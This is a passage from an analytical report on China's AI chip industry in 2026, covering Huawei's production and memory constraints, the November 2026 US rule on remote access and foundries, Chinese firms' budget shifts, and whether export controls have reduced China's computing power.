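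Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, said that its GLM-5.3-Flash model "ran entirely" on a cluster of 100,000 domestic chips and processed 62 trillion tokens before its formal release. Zhipu was describing a stealth trial, in which people use a model before the company has announced it, so the tokens were traffic from those users. Chen mistakenly cites this as an example of domestic chips in training. The mistake is easy to make because developers train large models on tens of trillions of tokens. China as a whole used about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, so Zhipu's total was about an eighth of one day's use. The trial is good evidence that a very large domestic cluster can serve a model, but it does not establish where Zhipu trained GLM-5.3-Flash.

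The Global Times also said that Spark-X2.6, a model released in October by the speech technology company iFlytek, was based on "fully domestic computing power". The phrase could refer to training, inference or both. If iFlytek trained the model entirely on Chinese chips, that would show such training is possible, but not how long it took or how its cost compared with training on Nvidia's hardware.

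### What limits production

Xu admitted that Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand even in China. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, compared with 5.9 million AI chips from Nvidia worldwide. Huawei's share is 20 percent of the two companies' combined chips but less than 4 percent of their computing power, because most of Nvidia's chips are much more powerful models.

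Many of Huawei's earlier chips also relied more on foreign parts than the market shares suggest. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its leading chip of 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, both of which Huawei had stockpiled. IDC's figures for Chinese suppliers show who designed and sold the chips, but are little guide to whether China could make more without foreign parts.

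As the stockpiles run down, Huawei depends more on SMIC. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. SMIC still lacks EUV machines, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese companies to produce their own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

Defects make large chips especially expensive. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is roughly e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die in square millimetres. Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip and an assumed yield of 70 percent. At the same defect density, about 18 percent of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would be good, compared with 35 percent of the 950's 400-square-millimetre dies. Actual yields may be higher,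 because manufacturers can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest. The difference in yield is probably why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller, even though this left less room for arithmetic circuits.

In 2026 memory was an even tighter limit. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the American restrictions of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects the last of them to go into chips in 2026. It divides Huawei's output for the year by source of memory:

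- 750,000 950PRs, which use ordinary memory instead of HBM
- 430,000 910Cs, with stockpiled or smuggled HBM
- 240,000 950DTs, with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 950DTs, with smuggled HBM

The smuggling estimate is little more than a guess, but the list shows how scarce the 950DT, the better version of the 950, is. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of them at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. That is half of the year's estimated production.

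The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to increase the number of wafers it starts for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month by the end of 2028. Even so, Epoch AI calculates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte, which together give it a nearly 200-fold advantage. By 2028, the first ratio should fall to 11, but the second should rise to 9 as Nvidia's chips improve, leaving an advantage of about 100-fold.

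American export controls also cover equipment needed to make HBM, including the machines that fill the tiny vertical holes connecting a stack's layers with metal. Chinese companies can still buy most chip-bonding equipment, and they are doing so. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. The Chinese equipment maker Naura presented its own hybrid bonding machine in March 2026. A plant in Hefei began producing high-purity gases for chipmaking in June, according to the financial news outlet Yicai (2026).

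China's chip industry looks much stronger when measured by total output. Chinese factories made 484 billion chips in 2025, nearly four and a half times as many as in 2015, according to Wang (2026), in *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*. Much of that growth was in older types of chip, and AI chips are a tiny fraction of the total.

### CSIA's warnings

In mid-2026 CSIA and its officers were more worried about the boom than one would expect from Huawei's sales claims. According to *AI super cycle lifts semiconductors* (Li, 2026), the association warned that AI was distorting demand, straining capacity, driving up memory prices and overheating investment. Shortages can distort demand because customers who expect to receive only part of an order ask for more than they need. Chipmakers then risk building factories for sales that never happen.

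At a conference in Shenzhen on 26 June, Wei reported that Chinese chip designers' sales had grown 24.8 percent in 2025, to 826 billion yuan, but said the industry lacked top talent and had too many design companies with fewer than a hundred employees. Few companies of that size can afford the large software team that an AI chip needs in addition to hardware engineers. Li (2026), in *China's IC design boom nears CNY1 trillion*, also cited the gap with CUDA and weaknesses in computing architecture. Wei had identified dependence on Nvidia's software and architecture as a problem in November 2025, when he proposed his stacked chip. Small designers also compete with one another, and with Huawei, for scarce production capacity and memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei takes 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, leaving 25 percent for all other Chinese designers, including Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu.

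## Whether US export controls have sped up China's chipmaking

Until late 2026, Chinese AI companies that couldn't get enough chips at home were able to rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, and some Chinese chip designers could still order from TSMC. On 19 November a new BIS rule restricted both. It also revived an old argument over whether American controls hold China's AI industry back or push it to make its own substitutes.

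### The rule of November 2026

American controls had mostly applied to physical chips. A Chinese company could not import Nvidia's best chips, but it could pay a data centre in Malaysia to run its models on them. For example, the New York Times reported that a firm called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). BIS (2026) said the new rule would stop companies from getting around existing restrictions this way. Unusually, it added that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

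Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the move the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. According to Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to know who at Nvidia had been aware of possible breaches of the export rules. Huang was chief executive again by the end of the month.

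Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is also covered. The threshold for "significant" is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients.

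An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit of 12,000,000 allows roughly 760 of them. It allows only about 220 of the newer B300s, or three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia, with at least 160,000 Huawei chips, would have more than a hundred times as much computing power as the limit allows. A Chinese company can still rent enough computing power abroad for experiments or a small service, but probably not enough to train a leading model.

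Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so operators cannot split a Chinese customer's work among several sites that each stay below the limit. The rule also covers chips that an operator bought for other customers and later lets Chinese companies use. Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of these older arrangements can be contested.

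BIS also began requiring licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it saw a high risk that chips sent there would end up in China. Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt, though their suppliers must report the shipments.

The third change concerns foundries, which already had to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer was a restricted AI chip. TSMC could overcome that presumption for certain Chinese designs by checking their computing power and other technical features. It no longer can, and the affected customers now need a licence unless an exception applies. According to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), the American list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and two Taiwanese companies, but none from mainland China.

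TSMC responded by suspending some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below. It generally limits the affected customers to 28 and 40 nanometres, without high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or advanced packaging. One source said some Chinese AI chip designers could use TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect. Morales (2026) points out in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that the 14- and 16-nanometre processes are a decade old and that the rule also threatens chips for phones, televisions and cars.

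### Replies from Beijing

China's commerce ministry replied on 17 November, two days before the rule took effect. It accused Washington of abusing export controls and threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). On the same day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" (蔺, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*, 2026). Neither ministry named a specific measure or told Chinese companies what to buy.

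CSIA does not appear to have published a reply by early December. In December 2024, it warned buyers about American chips within a day. Its members' interests may have differed more this time, because Chinese designers lost access to TSMC while Chinese foundries stood to gain their orders.

### Effects in the first weeks

Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (a little over $4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. It is now considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers, according to unnamed sources cited by Reuters in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Huawei would probably remain its largest Chinese supplier, and the Tencent-backed chipmaker Enflame might receive more business. Alibaba plans to spend more on its own T-Head chips. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, also plans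 to spend more on its own chips while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon. None of the three has settled on an amount, because they don't yet know how strictly Washington will enforce the rule.

Chinese technology companies may not find enough chips to buy. Half of Tencent's 30 billion yuan would buy about 100,000 Ascend 950DTs at the 20,000 dollars each that Epoch AI assumes. That is almost a third of Epoch AI's production estimate for 2026, and Tencent is only one customer. Chips that Alibaba and ByteDance design themselves also need a foundry, and the same rule has made TSMC and Samsung harder to use.

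Reuters' sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one expects Tencent's overall spending to fall in 2027. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China." Executives have reasons to complain about a rule that hurts them, but these two were speaking to investors, who would not welcome the news.

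The Business Times reported that the hourly price of renting a B300 fell from 7.72 dollars at the end of October to 7.19 in late November, and that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The lower price is consistent with weaker Chinese demand, though rental prices can fall for other reasons.

Smaller AI companies have less room to adjust. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take a year or more between releases if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. The chip rule was only a week old when Reuters reported the delay, though news reports have linked the two. One of Reuters' sources attributed the delay partly to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against distillation, in which a developer trains a model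 on a stronger model's answers. The chip rule could push the release into 2027.

### Demand for Chinese chips

People who say the controls have backfired usually point to demand for Chinese chips. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that Washington may have given Huawei and Cambricon the demand that subsidies never could. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants to sell to China, called the controls a failure in May 2025. The best evidence for this view is the change since 2020. Imports still dominated the market that year, even though the Chinese government had promoted domestic chips since at least 2000. By 2025 Chinese suppliers had 41 percent of AI chip shipments in the country.

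But over the same period, the Chinese government also began to steer companies away from Nvidia, so American controls were not the only obstacle to its sales. In January 2026, BIS (2026) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and began to judge applications case by case. The H200 qualified for this review, with a TPP of 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. Few H200s reached China even then, because Beijing had told companies to use Nvidia chips only abroad.

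Beijing also favoured Chinese chips in other ways. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* cites a November 2025 Reuters report of a directive that new state-funded data centres must use them. The government also offered energy subsidies of up to 50 percent to companies that bought domestic chips, which use more electricity for the same work. The article presents the directive as proof that American policy backfired, although by its own account the directive came shortly after Washington had relaxed its restrictions. Beijing was therefore not simply making up for a shortage caused by those restrictions.

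The new budgets for 2027 are better evidence of the effect of American controls. Beijing allowed Chinese companies to use Nvidia chips abroad, and they planned to spend billions of dollars doing so. They began to move that money to Chinese suppliers only after Washington restricted the foreign data centres. Within China, by contrast, Beijing's own policy kept the H200 out in 2026.

The two causes are partly linked. Beijing might never have risked turning Nvidia away if Washington had not repeatedly shown that it could stop chip deliveries. CSIA based its 2024 warning on the risk of such stoppages. TrendForce's forecasts for 2025 come closest to a comparison with and without a control. When Washington allowed H20 sales to China again, the firm raised its estimate of the foreign share of China's AI chip purchases by seven percentage points. The difference is a rough estimate of the effect of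 restricting one chip, but it comes from forecasts, and Beijing soon discouraged purchases of the H20.

### The ability to make them

More orders do not necessarily produce more chips. Huawei was already unable to meet demand in 2026, and when a supplier has sold out, new customers first drive up the price. The 950DT's 60 percent price increase fits this pattern. Higher prices give Huawei and its suppliers more money for research and new production lines, but new lines need machines, and the United States and its allies restrict many of the most important ones.

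Supporters of the controls therefore emphasize those on equipment and memory more than those on finished chips. Their best evidence is Epoch AI's work on how much shortages of advanced lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limit Huawei. Even *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* concedes that Washington had some success keeping the latest manufacturing equipment out of China.

The counterargument is that restrictions on equipment also create customers for Chinese toolmakers. A foundry that can buy a proven American machine has little reason to spend months testing a Chinese one, but without that option it has to help the Chinese supplier find and fix the faults. Naura's hybrid bonding machine and the planned growth in HBM production at the memory maker CXMT are the sort of progress one would expect if this argument is right. Some of it would probably have happened anyway, since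 the state was funding domestic chipmaking long before 2022.

Not every new factory is evidence that export controls have sped up China's chipmaking. China's spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than a quarter in 2023, the first full year of the controls, but many of the machines came from abroad. Chinese companies may have hurried to buy them before further restrictions. In that case, the controls sped up construction temporarily while China remained dependent on foreign equipment.

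Software is the area the controls have most plausibly sped up. DeepSeek has written or adapted much of the software its models need to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and it would have had little reason to if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted. Engineers can improve software without a lithography machine. Each component they publish also makes Ascend easier for other customers to use, and those customers may find more faults to fix.

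The new foundry restrictions will test the argument in manufacturing. Designers that lose access to TSMC will send more of their orders to SMIC, which may gain experience and revenue. In the short run, though, they will compete with Huawei for SMIC's limited capacity, and China will probably have fewer AI chips than if TSMC had kept making some of them.

### Total computing power

China could make more chips because of the controls and still end up with less computing power, if the domestic chips it gains don't make up for the foreign chips it loses. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* doesn't estimate how much computing power China would have had without the controls, but the figures for 2026 allow a rough estimate.

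Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI chips account for less than 4 percent of the computing power that Huawei and Nvidia together produce in 2026, so Nvidia's output is more than 24 times Huawei's. Assuming that Huawei would have made no AI chips without the controls is very generous to their critics. Even on that assumption, China would have lost computing power overall if its companies would otherwise have bought an extra 1/24, or about 4 percent, of Nvidia's output.

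Counting other Chinese suppliers raises the break-even point somewhat. Those that IDC names shipped about two-thirds as many chips as Huawei in the first half of 2026. If their chips were as powerful as Huawei's and also existed only because of the controls, the break-even point would be about 7 percent of the chips Nvidia makes in the year, or 410,000 of 5.9 million. Tencent's original Nvidia budget for 2027 would buy about 100,000 B300s at 40,000 dollars each, and Alibaba planned to spend even more abroad. Without any controls, Chinese companies would very likely have bought more than 410,000 extra chips, unless Beijing had stopped them.

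On this evidence, the controls have so far left China with less computing power. Most recent commentary agrees about the short term. Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) say the restrictions reduce access to chips now and strengthen the incentive to develop Chinese ones. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, expect slower model development and a harder push for self-reliance. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, quotes Chinese analysts who concede that tighter controls could partly constrain access to advanced computing power. The concession is notable because it appeared in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper that usually stresses how such controls fail.

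The controls would therefore backfire only if Chinese chipmakers improved so much faster under them that they eventually made up for the computing power China had lost. But Epoch AI forecasts that in 2028 Huawei will be even further behind Nvidia if it has to rely on Chinese HBM. A breakthrough in memory or lithography could prove that forecast wrong, as could a design like Wei Shaojun's stacked chip, if someone built it and it worked as he claimed.

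*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China despite the controls. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly 1.1 million H100s, with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 17 billion. Huawei's estimated 1.5 million chips for 2026, at the Ascend 950's TPP of 8,000 each, come to 12 billion. If these estimates are right, the restricted chips have given China more computing power than a full year of Huawei's production.

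### The gap with the United States and Washington's leverage

Estimates of the gap between the two countries measure different things. In November 2025 Wei put China's total computing power at about a seventh of America's, counting everything already installed, including Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought before the restrictions. Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia covers one year's production, and many of Nvidia's chips go to countries other than the United States. The two figures are compatible, but the production figure is a better guide to the future because AI companies replace old chips and keep adding new ones.

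Less computing power does not necessarily mean weaker models. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with 2 to 3 trillion. Yet CNBC reported at the end of November that, according to Tao, the performance gap between leading American and Chinese models could widen through 2027. CNBC attributed this to restrictions on both distillation and Nvidia chips.

The chairman of the US House Select Committee on the CCP said in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the November rule is meant to protect America's lead in AI. Washington can also use access to chips as a bargaining tool. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In November 2026 it could threaten to cut off foreign data centres from future chips because their owners wanted to keep buying from Nvidia. Licence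 applications also give American officials some idea of how much computing power Chinese companies use abroad, and for what.

If Chinese companies no longer needed foreign chips, Washington could not slow a Chinese laboratory by refusing a licence, and it would know less about what the laboratory was training. Restrictions on lithography machines, memory equipment and design software would still matter while Chinese factories needed foreign supplies, probably into the 2030s for the most advanced machines. American AI companies could also keep making their models harder to distil, which would work regardless of whose chips a Chinese laboratory used.
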